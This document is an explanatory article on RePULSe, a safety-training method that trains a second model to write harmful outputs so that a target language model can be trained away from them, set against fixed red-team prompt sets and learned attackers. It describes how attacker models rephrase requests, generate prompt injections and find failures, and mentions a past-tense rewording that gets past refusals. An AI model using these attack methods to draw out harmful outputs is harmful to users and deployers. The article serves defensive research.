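# Training a language model against a learned generator of bad outputs, compared with fixed red-team prompts

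## Why rare bad outputs survive ordinary training

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A model trained only on web pages and books will also reproduce offensive, false or dangerous material from them, so developers train it further to avoid such outputs. They commonly use stored red-team prompts, which are requests that people or programs wrote to make a model misbehave. A newer approach uses a second model. Usually the second model generates prompts that lead the first to produce bad outputs, but in a method called RePULSe it generates the bad outputs itself. In both cases, the developer then trains the first model to lower its probability of producing those outputs.

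The target model is the one the developer wants to make safer. Adding a second model to generate bad outputs takes extra computing, but this is justified because ordinary training has a weakness that shows up only with rare failures.

### How a model learns from its own outputs

Give a language model the same prompt twice and it may write two different answers. The model is really a probability distribution: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible output. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, the paper that introduced RePULSe, write this distribution as a product. In slightly simpler symbols:

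p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and y₁ to y_T are its tokens, the words or word fragments that the model emits in order. Every factor is greater than zero because the softmax, the function that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities, never returns zero. So every string, however bad, has some probability after every prompt, and training can reduce that probability but not to zero.

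To identify bad outputs, developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number r(x, y). They train it on human judgements, typically choices between two outputs. A low number indicates an unwanted output, and when an experiment needs a yes or no, the researchers pick a threshold and count anything below it as a low-reward output. The reward model only approximates what people want, so any method that relies on it will miss harmful outputs that it scores well.

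Reinforcement learning then uses these scores. The target model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update to the target model's weights makes high-scoring outputs likelier. The direction of the update is the policy gradient:

E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

E is an average over prompts from the training set and outputs sampled from the target model. ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of output y fastest. b is a baseline, often the average score of other outputs to the same prompt. The update pushes an output's probability up if it scores above the baseline and down if it scores below, in proportion to the gap. Subtracting b makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

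*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of outputs for one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It divides each output's gap from that average by the spread of scores in the group, then reinforces the outputs above the average and suppresses those below.

Reward alone makes a poor goal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the model with the highest average reward is one that puts all its probability on the single best-scoring output. Developers therefore charge the model for drifting from its original self, p₀, and they measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

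D_KL(p ‖ p₀) = E[ log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) ], with y sampled from p

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the trained model puts probability on outputs that the original found unlikely. With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises the average of r minus β times this divergence. Korbak and colleagues give the exact optimum:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

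where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. So the penalty itself keeps bad outputs alive. In one experiment Zhao and colleagues set the weight to 2. At that setting, an output that scores ten points below another has its odds against the other cut by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, and a perfectly trained model would cut them no further.

### Why the signal fades

Real training does not reach even that optimum. Zhao and colleagues explain that the policy gradient averages over the target model's own samples, so training directly pushes down a bad output only when the model samples it. This happens less often as the model improves. In that average, an output y contributes p(y | x) · (r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x), so its correction is weighted by its probability.

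A toy case shows how slowly ordinary training removes a rare bad output. Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, a good one with reward +1 and a bad one with reward −1. Let ε be the probability of the bad one and z the internal score that sets it, so that ε = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average reward is 1 − 2ε, and its slope in z is −2ε(1 − ε). Each step moves z in proportion to that slope, and a small change in z changes ε by only ε(1 − ε) times as much. When ε is small, each step therefore lowers it by about 2ε² times the learning rate, so ε shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Reducing ε to one in a million takes about a thousand times as many steps as reducing it to one in a thousand. If every step had a bad output to train against, z would fall at a steady rate and ε would shrink by a constant factor each step.

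That calculation also flatters ordinary training, since it uses the exact average. Real training has only samples. Take a failure with probability one in a million. The chance that a million independent samples all miss it is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the developer needs about three million samples. A single group of 64 outputs, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, contains it with probability 0.0064%.

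The problem is sharper in GRPO, because when every output in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the average and the update is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this happens as readily when the outputs are all right as when they are all wrong. If each output is good with probability q, a group of g outputs is all good or all bad with probability q^g + (1 − q)^g, which approaches one as q approaches one. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) discusses this quantity. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, the share of steps without any signal rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training.

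Those runs used right-or-wrong rewards. A reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rare. But when every sampled output is acceptable, the scores only separate the good from the slightly better, and they carry no information about a failure that wasn't sampled. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, that the expected gradient for a prompt is no larger than a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its rewards. When nearly all of the model's outputs to a prompt score alike, learning on that prompt nearly stops, whatever the score is. Rare failures also have little effect on the average reward. An output that scores twenty points below the rest and appears once in a million samples lowers the average by 0.00002 points.

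Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training can make bad outputs less likely even if the model never sampled them. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of good outputs leaves less for the others. Networks also generalise, so training against one insult lowers the probability of similar insults. If generalisation were strong enough, rare failures would go away without anyone having to find them.

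Measurements suggest that ordinary safety training does not eliminate rare harmful outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests with no attack wording. They measured the share of requests that produced a harmful output when the model chose its most likely token at every step, then the share that produced at least one harmful output in 10,000 random samples. The share rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five.

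An automatic judge decided which outputs were harmful, and with 10,000 samples per request, a false alarm rate of just one in 10,000 would be enough to flag 63% of requests. But even if every flag on Olmo's outputs were a false alarm, the judge's error rate on that model would be only about two in 100,000. That is too low to account for Llama's 74% unless the judge errs much more often on Llama's writing. The experiment shows that rare failures outlast safety training, but not whether the fading signal is the cause, because developers combine several training methods and Angell and colleagues tested only finished models.

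How much this matters depends on traffic. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, the complement of the 37% above. Angell and colleagues put the use of language models at billions of queries a day, and each billion brings about a thousand such failures. Together, users draw far more samples from a model than a training run does, so they reach much rarer outputs.

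### Two separate choices

A developer who wants more failures to train on can change the source of the prompts or the source of the bad outputs.

Prompts can come from a fixed prompt set, which stays the same while the target model trains, or from a prompt generator, a second model that learns to write prompts that make the target model fail. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, state the usual objective for such a generator π:

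maximise E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

R(y) measures how unwanted the target model's output y is, and π_ref is an ordinary language model that keeps the generated prompts close to natural text. This is the same reinforcement learning as before, with the target model's misbehaviour as the reward. A good attack makes a rare failure common. If a request fails once in a million tries when worded plainly and once in ten when worded cleverly, a group of eight samples on the clever version contains a failure 57% of the time, which gives the policy gradient a failure to penalise. Whether the correction carries over to other prompts again depends on generalisation.

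Bad outputs can come from the target model's own samples or from an output generator, a second model that learns to write low-reward outputs for any prompt it is given. With a generator, the developer can use ordinary prompts. Training against its outputs directly targets the model's rare failures on those prompts, but does not find prompts missing from the set.

The six cases fall into place as follows.

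- Fixed red-team prompt sets combine stored prompts with the target model's own outputs.
- RePULSe combines stored prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary, with an output generator.
- Self-RedTeam, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, has one model write attacks and answer them.
- Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, train an attacker to reword harmful requests, and the target model answers them.
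- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, train a generator of prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that a model reads) and then train the target model on its own attempts at the attacked tasks.
- Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, do much the same at OpenAI, at far larger scale and with attacker and defenders learning together.

| | Bad outputs from the target model's own samples | Bad outputs from an output generator |
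|---|---|---|
| **Fixed prompt set** | Fixed red-team prompt sets | RePULSe |
| **Prompt generator** | Self-RedTeam, CHASE, PIPETTE, GPT-Red | none of the six |

The empty cell could be filled, and Zhao and colleagues suggest running their output generator on prompts that an attack has found. Methods in the crowded cell differ in whether the prompts change while the target model trains. CHASE and PIPETTE first collect their generator's successful attacks and then train the target model on that collection, so the prompts are fixed during the second stage even though a learned model wrote them.

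### Adversarial training as a search inside a minimisation

All of these methods are forms of adversarial training, which has a standard mathematical statement from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the classifier's weights, and L is the loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. The inner maximisation searches a set S of allowed changes for the change δ that gives the largest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even under that change.

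For a language model, the outer problem is to adjust the target model, and the inner problem is to find its failures. Liu and colleagues treat the two problems as a game in which the attacker tries to lower a reward and the defender tries to raise it. A fixed prompt set amounts to the saved results of one inner search. A prompt generator searches by learning, and can search again after the target model changes.

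The min-max form is attractive because it guarantees that no allowed attack works if the loss is small for every allowed change. But the guarantee holds only if the inner search finds something close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that theirs did, because 100,000 random starting points around the same image led to very similar losses. There is less reason for confidence with text. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems. The search may miss the worst variation on a training prompt, or the training prompts may not cover the language people use. They argue that earlier work dealt mainly with the search and neglected coverage, which is how a model can refuse an elaborately optimised attack and then comply with the same request in the past tense.

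With an output generator, the inner search is over outputs instead of prompts. This search has to weigh how bad an output is against how likely the target model is to write it. The model gives every string some nonzero probability, so a search for badness alone could always pick the worst-scoring string, even one the model would practically never produce.

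## RePULSe: training a generator of low-reward outputs

RePULSe, short for "Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences", handles this trade-off with a formula for the distribution that the generator's outputs should follow on each prompt. Zhao and colleagues train the generator to match that distribution.

### The low-reward distribution

This low-reward distribution, σ, starts from the target model's own probabilities and shifts them towards outputs that the reward model scores badly. It comes in two versions. The exponential form is

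σ(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(−β · r(x, y)) / Z

and the threshold form is

σ(y | x) = p(y | x) / Z if r(x, y) < η, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the target model, r is the reward, and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. In the exponential form, the positive number β sets how much weight low-reward outputs get. This β multiplies the reward, whereas the KL weight β in the previous section divided it. In the threshold form, η is the score below which an output counts as bad.

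The exponential form is the optimum that Korbak and colleagues derived for KL-penalised training, with the sign of the reward flipped and the current target model in place of the original model. So σ is the distribution that would result from training a copy of the target model to minimise reward, with a penalty for drifting from the target model.

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs: A is good, B is mediocre, and C and D are bad. With β = 1, the exponential form multiplies each probability by e^(−r). That gives 0.9 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.045 for A, 0.099 for B, 0.0009 × e⁵ ≈ 0.134 for C and 0.0001 × e⁷ ≈ 0.110 for D. Dividing each product by the sum of all four, Z ≈ 0.387, gives σ. The table also shows σ for β = 5 and for a threshold of −4.

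| Output | Reward | Target model p | σ with β = 1 | σ with β = 5 | σ with η = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.9 | 0.116 | under 0.0001 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.099 | 0.256 | under 0.0001 | 0 |
| C | −5 | 0.0009 | 0.345 | 0.0004 | 0.9 |
| D | −7 | 0.0001 | 0.283 | 0.9996 | 0.1 |

The target model writes C or D once in a thousand tries. With β = 1, they make up 63% of σ.

Earlier work mostly reweighted a fixed original model, but in RePULSe σ changes whenever the target model does. Suppose training has cut C's probability tenfold, to 0.00009. With β = 1, C's share of σ then falls from 35% to 5% and D's rises from 28% to 41%, so the generator shifts toward D, the failure that training has not yet dealt with. If σ were still based on the original model, C's share would remain 35%. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried that fixed version, and it did worse.

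They also briefly tried the threshold form and found it worse than the exponential form. They suspect this is because it gives a weaker learning signal. If the generator starts as a copy of the target model and writes five outputs, the chance that none of them is C or D is 99.5%. In that case, the threshold form gives every output zero weight, and the generator learns nothing. With the exponential form and β = 1, a batch of four As and one B puts 83% of the weight on B, so the generator moves towards lower scores before it writes a bad output. This helps only if slightly worse outputs lead to much worse ones, as a hesitant refusal might be closer to compliance than a firm one. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) also noted that a graded target gives a smoother signal than a threshold, in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, an earlier paper that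 supplied much of RePULSe's method.

The exponential form's drawback depends on β. At β = 1, the signal still fades, which RePULSe is supposed to prevent. Once training has cut the probabilities of C and D a hundredfold, their combined share of σ is under 2%. A larger β delays this, and Zhao and colleagues usually got their best results with β between 5 and 30, depending on the scale of the rewards. But at β = 5, a two-point difference in reward outweighs a 22,000-fold difference in probability, so D takes almost all of σ even though the target model writes C nine times as often. A generator that matched this σ perfectly would hardly ever write C, the more common failure. The threshold form would keep the nine-to-one ratio.

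In practice the generator may not get that far. Zhao and colleagues speculate that a lower learning rate for the generator has much the same effect as a smaller β early in training. Still, covering σ is a different goal from covering the target model's failures, and the two differ more as β grows.

### Sampling from σ

No one can draw outputs from σ directly, because Z is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ outputs of 20 tokens, which was the length limit in one of the RePULSe experiments. For any single output, though, p · exp(−βr) is easy to compute, and self-normalised importance sampling needs only that. It borrows outputs from another distribution, q, and corrects for the difference. In RePULSe, q is the output generator. For each prompt:

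1. Draw K outputs from q.
2. Give each output the raw weight p(y | x) · exp(−β · r(x, y)) / q(y | x).
3. Divide each raw weight by the sum of all K, so that the weights add up to one. Z would appear in every weight, so it cancels.
4. Wherever training calls for an average over σ, use the weighted average over the K outputs instead.

In the same four-output example with β = 1, a generator might write A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and produce a batch of three Cs, one B and one D. The raw weights are 0.223 for each C, 0.495 for B and 1.097 for D. After normalising, the three Cs together have 30% of the weight, B has 22% and D has 49%. Each C gets a small weight because the generator writes C too often, and the single D gets almost half the total because the generator writes D too rarely.

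The true shares of C, B and D are 35%, 26% and 28%, so one batch gives only a rough estimate. Much of the noise averages out across many batches, but dividing by each batch's own total also introduces a bias, which does not average out when the batches stay small. 59% of the batches from this generator contain no D and so give it no weight.

RePULSe uses small batches. Zhao and colleagues drew five outputs per prompt when the target model was SmolLM-135M and four when it was Llama-3.2-1B. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed that importance sampling, including the self-normalised version, needs about exp(KL(σ ‖ q)) samples, as long as the logarithms of the weights do not vary too widely. Each extra unit of divergence therefore multiplies the required sample by about 2.7, and five samples are enough only if the divergence is below about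 1.6. The rule gives orders of magnitude, so it is a loose guide for batches this small, but it explains why the generator has to be close to σ before the weights can correct the remaining difference.

### Contrastive twist learning

A language model chooses one token at a time, while the reward model scores only the finished output. To write outputs in the proportions that σ requires, the generator has to take into account, after every token, how likely a bad ending has become. A twist function, ψ, measures this. For the first t tokens of an output, the ideal twist is

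ψ(y₁, …, y_t) ∝ Σ p(rest | x, y₁, …, y_t) · exp(−β · r(x, y))

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the output. This is the average of exp(−βr) over the target model's own continuations.

Suppose outputs A and C begin with one token, and B and D begin with another. The target model chooses the A/C token with probability 0.9009 and the B/D token with probability 0.0991. With β = 1, the tokens' twists are 0.198 and 2.106, respectively. Multiplying each probability by its twist and rescaling the results to sum to 1 raises the B/D token's probability from about 10% to 54%, which is exactly the probability that an output sampled from σ begins with that token.

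Computing ideal twists would again mean summing over all continuations, so Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024 to learn them, and called the method contrastive twist learning. Let π be the distribution over openings that the current twists imply. For every length t, the method reduces the KL divergence from σ's openings to π's. The direction of each update is

E_σ[ ∇ log ψ ] − E_π[ ∇ log ψ ]

The first term raises the twist of openings that are common under σ, and the second lowers the twist of openings that are common under the current approximation. When the two distributions agree, the terms cancel and learning stops. Both distributions are hard to sample from, so the method estimates both averages with importance sampling. The weights for σ come from the actual rewards of finished outputs, so information about the ending reaches the early tokens.

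In one of the 2024 tests, Zhao and colleagues used a small story-writing model and looked for story openings that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by sampling the model directly could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Steering each token with the trained twists produced nearly exact samples from σ in orders of magnitude fewer attempts. The twists were trained on approximate samples, so the researchers did not need a set of toxic stories to start with. This is good evidence that the method can find rare outputs, though only for one prompt and one small model.

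That earlier version stored the twists in one of two places. A small addition to the base model had limited capacity, and a separate language model had to run next to the base model for every token it generated. RePULSe trains the generator q directly as a full language model and works out the twist from it:

log ψ(y₁, …, y_t) = log q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The twist is now how much more likely the generator q is than the target model to choose that token. Only q has to run during generation, and a single pass of the target model over the finished text gives the target model's token probabilities.

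In each training step, the generator writes four or five outputs for each prompt in the batch, and the reward model scores them. Contrastive twist learning updates the generator. The target model is then trained away from these same outputs, using their importance weights, and is also trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on outputs it writes itself. Both models change at every step, so the generator is always training toward a σ that has just changed.

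The generator has to be a separate model, because samples drawn from the target model itself would bring back the fading signal.

### Mass-covering and mode-seeking divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so a developer can measure the distance between the generator and σ in two ways:

KL(σ ‖ q) = Σ σ(y) · log( σ(y) / q(y) )

KL(q ‖ σ) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / σ(y) )

KL(σ ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ σ) are both zero when q equals σ, but they differ when the generator neglects some outputs. KL(σ ‖ q) is called mass-covering because it weights each term by σ, so it grows large when q almost never produces something that has a sizeable share of σ. KL(q ‖ σ) weights each term by q, so outputs that the generator never produces add nothing. It is called mode-seeking because the generator can settle on one peak, or mode, of σ while the divergence stays limited.

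With β = 1, a generator that writes only C has an infinite mass-covering divergence, because it gives zero probability to A, B and D, and σ does not. Its mode-seeking divergence is only log(1/0.345), or about 1.06. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves more generally that a generator that perfectly reproduces one separate part of a distribution has a mode-seeking divergence of minus the logarithm of that part's share. The divergence would still be about 1.06 if the other 65% of σ were spread over a thousand different failures.

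Reweighting cannot recover D from this generator, because importance weights only rescale outputs that the generator has produced, and it never produces D.

A real language model gives every output some probability, but that changes little. If the generator gives A, B and D a probability of one in a million each, its mass-covering divergence is 7.7 instead of infinite, and its mode-seeking divergence is still 1.06. At five outputs per batch, D would appear about once in 200,000 batches.

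Both directions have their minimum at σ, so the choice between them matters only because generators are limited and training stops early. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the mode-seeking direction tends to end in collapse under these conditions. A model can concentrate on one acceptable output by learning one token at each position, but to spread its probability over all acceptable outputs in the right proportions, it has to get every branching point right. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the negated reward, with a KL penalty, would train the generator in this mode-seeking direction.

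Zhao and colleagues chose the mass-covering divergence because they want the generator to produce as many kinds of bad output as possible. A model that answers users needs only one good answer to a prompt, but if the generator produces only one bad answer, training does not target the others.

Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 how much the choice matters by comparing contrastive twist learning with two other methods. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) also minimises the mass-covering divergence, but over whole outputs at once. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises the mode-seeking divergence. The table gives the mass-covering divergence of each trained generator, where lower is better.

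| Task | Contrastive twist learning | DPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| One-star reviews | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Filling in missing text | 8.87 | 4.90 | 14.07 |

PPO had the worst mass-covering divergence on every task. On the toxic stories it had the best mode-seeking divergence, at 0.98 against 1.11 for contrastive twist learning, so each method did best on the divergence it was minimising. The mass-covering gap on that task is small, since by the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis PPO's generator would need only about 30% more samples. The gap on the third task is huge, but there the two mass-covering methods trained on exact samples from σ and PPO did not. The case for mass-covering training therefore rests more on the argument about neglected outputs than on these measurements.

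Zhao and colleagues concluded that DPG may be the better choice when exact samples are available and contrastive twist learning when they are not. RePULSe has no exact samples, and when Zhao and colleagues tried DPG in it, all the generator's outputs for a prompt were sometimes identical. The normalised weights still add up to one, so DPG treated that output as if it had all the probability under σ and made it more likely, which made the next batch even more likely to be identical. In contrastive twist learning, the second term of the update cancels the first in such a batch, so the generator does not change. This prevents the feedback loop but does not push the generator towards other outputs.

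The estimate of the mass-covering objective is also least reliable where coverage is worst, because the objective averages over σ but training estimates that average from the generator's own outputs. The generator that writes only C has an infinite divergence, yet each of its batches contains five Cs with equal importance weights, so it appears to match σ perfectly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, analyse this problem for the chi-square divergence, a related measure that also grows where q is too small. They alter a language model's parameters so that it produces a rare output more often, then use importance sampling to estimate how rare the output was originally. In a toy example where the altered model neglects half of the rare region, most batches miss that half, and the estimated divergence is far too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis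 likewise warn against using the variance of the observed samples to decide whether importance sampling has converged.

Yang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Zhao and colleagues about which divergence to use in training. They restrain their generator with a penalty modelled on the mode-seeking direction, because its largest terms fall on outputs that the generator produces often, and these can be measured from a batch. They acknowledge that this penalty cannot recover outputs that their search has missed. RePULSe's mass-covering objective cannot recover missed outputs either. D has no effect on training until the generator produces it, at which point the objective gives D a large weight and makes it more likely.

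### What the generator has to reach

RePULSe can reduce a failure directly only if the generator writes it often enough to affect training. Angell and colleagues, who also use importance sampling to measure rare harmful outputs, mix their generator's probabilities with the target model's at each token, so that the generator can write everything the target model can. This keeps the mass-covering divergence finite, but it doesn't make rare outputs common. In the four-output example, giving the target model a 10% share of the mixture guarantees D a probability of only one in 100,000.

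RePULSe uses far fewer samples than that. Zhao and colleagues trained it for two passes over 20,000 prompts, so the generator wrote only eight or ten outputs for each prompt in the whole run. The generator has to learn what bad outputs look like from some prompts and apply that to others, because it can't search for each prompt's failures separately. It will probably miss failures that are peculiar to a few prompts.

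The reward model also has to give the failure a low score. If it gives a harmful output a high score, σ assigns that output even less probability than the target model does, and training steers the generator away from it. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about the signal that guides their own search. The search wastes samples if the signal also favours some irrelevant outputs, but later steps in the method cannot make up for the signal missing some of the relevant ones.

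The outputs in Zhao and colleagues' paper show some of this waste. The generator mostly complied with harmful requests, as intended, but tended to write nonsense in response to harmless ones. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, the Llama generator drifted into a list of metals. This follows from the definition of σ, which has a separate Z for each prompt. If the worst that a model is likely to write about drinking water is nonsense, σ for that prompt consists largely of nonsense. Training against that nonsense may do some good, but it does little for safety.

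The prompts must also be able to elicit the failure, because the generator does not search for new prompts. Zhao and colleagues removed the longest prompts to save memory and stopped outputs at 20 tokens for SmolLM and 100 for Llama. The generator therefore could not find failures that appear only after a long document or on the second page of an answer.

Finally, the generator has to keep exploring, because σ changes as the target model learns. In the simplest experiment, which had a single prompt and two-token outputs, the generator followed the target model closely. Without a KL penalty, the target model narrowed to a few neutral words, each repeated, such as "member member", and the generator wrote the same first word followed by a vulgar one. With a strong KL penalty, both models produced much more varied outputs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fairly high penalties in their main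 experiments may have kept exploration from becoming a serious problem, and that it could become one at larger scale. They did not add any method to encourage exploration.

They also warn that exploration is probably harder when the original model is better trained. If that model rarely writes anything bad, a generator that starts as a copy of it rarely will either, and may have little to learn from. Results from Angell and colleagues suggest how much this could matter. Of the five models they tested, the least safe was Llama-3.2-1B, the larger of the two models in RePULSe's main experiments. Its most likely answer was harmful for 16.6% of the harmful requests, and 10,000 samples per request produced at least one harmful answer for 99.5% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, the same number of samples produced one for fewer than a fifth of the requests. A generator copied from Olmo would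 have to learn from differences in reward among acceptable answers, and no one has shown that these lead it to harmful ones.

A developer could give the generator a better start. Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by shifting the target model's internal activations away from refusal, without further training, which let them measure harmful outputs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues studied much rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. Their generator beat plain sampling by a factor of more than 800 on average, even after counting the computation used to train it. But those outputs contained particular tokens, so the model's own token probabilities could guide the search before it had found a single example. Harmful advice can't be identified by particular tokens in this way, and RePULSe's generator has only the reward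 model to guide it.

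## RePULSe: training the target model away from those outputs

Once the generator has written its outputs, RePULSe lowers their probability in the target model. Zhao and colleagues do this by adding one term to the ordinary policy gradient, so that each update moves the target model's weights in the direction

E_p[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(y | x) ] − α · E_σ[ ∇ log p(y | x) ]

The reward term, before the minus sign, is standard reinforcement learning on the target model's own outputs. In the main experiments, its reward includes a KL penalty. The suppression term, after the minus sign, is ordinary fine-tuning with the sign reversed, so it lowers the log-probability of outputs drawn from the low-reward distribution σ. The number α sets the strength of the suppression term, and α = 0 gives standard training.

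Zhao and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on the generator's outputs as well, with the average reward under σ as the baseline. This failed because nearly all of those outputs are bad. In a batch of Cs and Ds from the four-output example, C scores above average, so the update makes C more likely. The target model quickly learned to write outputs that were bad but not the worst. A higher baseline fixes this, but they show that raising it amounts to adding the suppression term, so they used that term alone.

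Of the α values tested, from 0.003 to 1, those between 0.1 and 0.2 usually gave the best results. Higher values reduced average reward too much, and lower ones left too many bad outputs.

### One training step

Each step uses a batch of 50 prompts for SmolLM, or 20 for Llama. RePULSe first samples outputs from the generator and trains the generator on them. It then uses the same outputs, with their importance weights, to estimate the suppression term. It computes the reward term from the target model's own outputs for the same prompts, then updates the target model once using both terms.

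Because the importance weights add up to one, the update suppresses outputs with total strength α on every prompt, even if the generator has produced nothing bad. The weights are relative to the batch, so if all five outputs are good, they share the full weight and the update lowers the probability of all of them. Zhao and colleagues expect little harm from this because good outputs get low weights, but that holds only when the batch also contains bad outputs.

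A RePULSe step takes roughly twice as long as a standard training step because it needs two sets of outputs. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the target model (about 800 instead of 1,600 for SmolLM). The finished target model runs without the generator, so using it takes no extra compute. But the developer still has the generator, a model trained to write harmful text, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

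### The objective behind the suppression term

Zhao and colleagues chose the suppression term for its simplicity. A short derivation that goes beyond their paper shows what it minimises when the samples from σ are exact. In the exponential form, the constant that normalises σ is Z = E_p[exp(−βr)]. Since ∇p = p · ∇ log p, its logarithm has the gradient

∇ log Z = (1/Z) · Σ ∇p · exp(−βr) = Σ (p · exp(−βr) / Z) · ∇ log p = E_σ[ ∇ log p ]

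The suppression term therefore performs gradient descent on α · log E_p[exp(−βr)]. In the threshold form, Z is the probability that an output scores below η, so the term lowers the log probability of a bad output.

In the earlier toy case, ordinary training slowed down because the slope of ε, the bad output's probability, approaches zero as ε shrinks. The threshold form avoids this by using log ε, whose slope, 1 − ε, approaches one, so ε keeps shrinking by a constant factor each step.

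The exponential form behaves this way only while bad outputs make up most of σ. In the toy case, they do until ε falls to about e^(−2β), or one in 22,000 when β = 5. Below that level, the push weakens in proportion to ε, as in ordinary training. With α = 0.1, however, it is still about 1,100 times as strong as the push from the reward term.

The four-output example shows how the two terms combine. The table uses α = 0.1, β = 1 and a baseline of 2.695, which is the target model's average reward. Each entry is the weight the update puts on raising an output's log-probability, so a negative entry pushes the log-probability down.

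| Output | Reward | Target model p | Reward term | Suppression term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.9 | +0.275 | −0.012 | +0.263 |
| B | 0 | 0.099 | −0.267 | −0.026 | −0.292 |
| C | −5 | 0.0009 | −0.007 | −0.035 | −0.041 |
| D | −7 | 0.0001 | −0.001 | −0.028 | −0.029 |

The suppression term makes the downward push six times as strong for C and 30 times as strong for D. It also adds a slight downward push on A and B, because both have some share of σ, but A still rises.

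### Risk and transformed rewards

Up to a factor of β, log E[exp(−βr)] is the entropic risk, a standard quantity in risk-sensitive decision-making. Minimising it raises the average reward and reduces the variance when β is small, while the worst outputs dominate when β is large. Zhao and colleagues compare RePULSe with another risk-sensitive approach, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which maximises the average reward of the worst few per cent of outcomes. The threshold form uses the same tail of bad outputs but reduces how often they occur, while CVaR also accounts for how bad they are. The simplest way to train for CVaR is to sample from the target model and discard everything outside the tail, which wastes almost all the samples.

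Zhao and colleagues also show that if the target model served as its own generator, RePULSe would be equivalent on average to standard reinforcement learning with a transformed reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − (α/Z) · φ(x, y)

Here φ is exp(−βr) in the exponential form. In the threshold form, φ is 1 for bad outputs and 0 for the rest. With the table's numbers, the transformation lowers C's reward from −5 to about −43 and D's from −7 to about −290, while A and B barely change. In the threshold form, the penalty for a bad output is inversely proportional to the probability of such outputs. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 100 when that probability is one in a thousand and 100,000 when it is one in a million.

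The target model receives the penalty only when it writes the bad output itself. If a penalty of 100,000 arrives once in a million samples, training goes a very long time without any signal and then makes one huge update. Training on the generator's samples gives the same average update in small, frequent steps. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler transformed reward that leaves out Z, because Z differs from prompt to prompt. Without Z, the penalty no longer grows as failures become rarer.

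Zhao and colleagues argue informally that, with a KL penalty, the optimal model still produces some bad outputs, so any model that produces them less often must have a lower average return, meaning reward minus the KL penalty.

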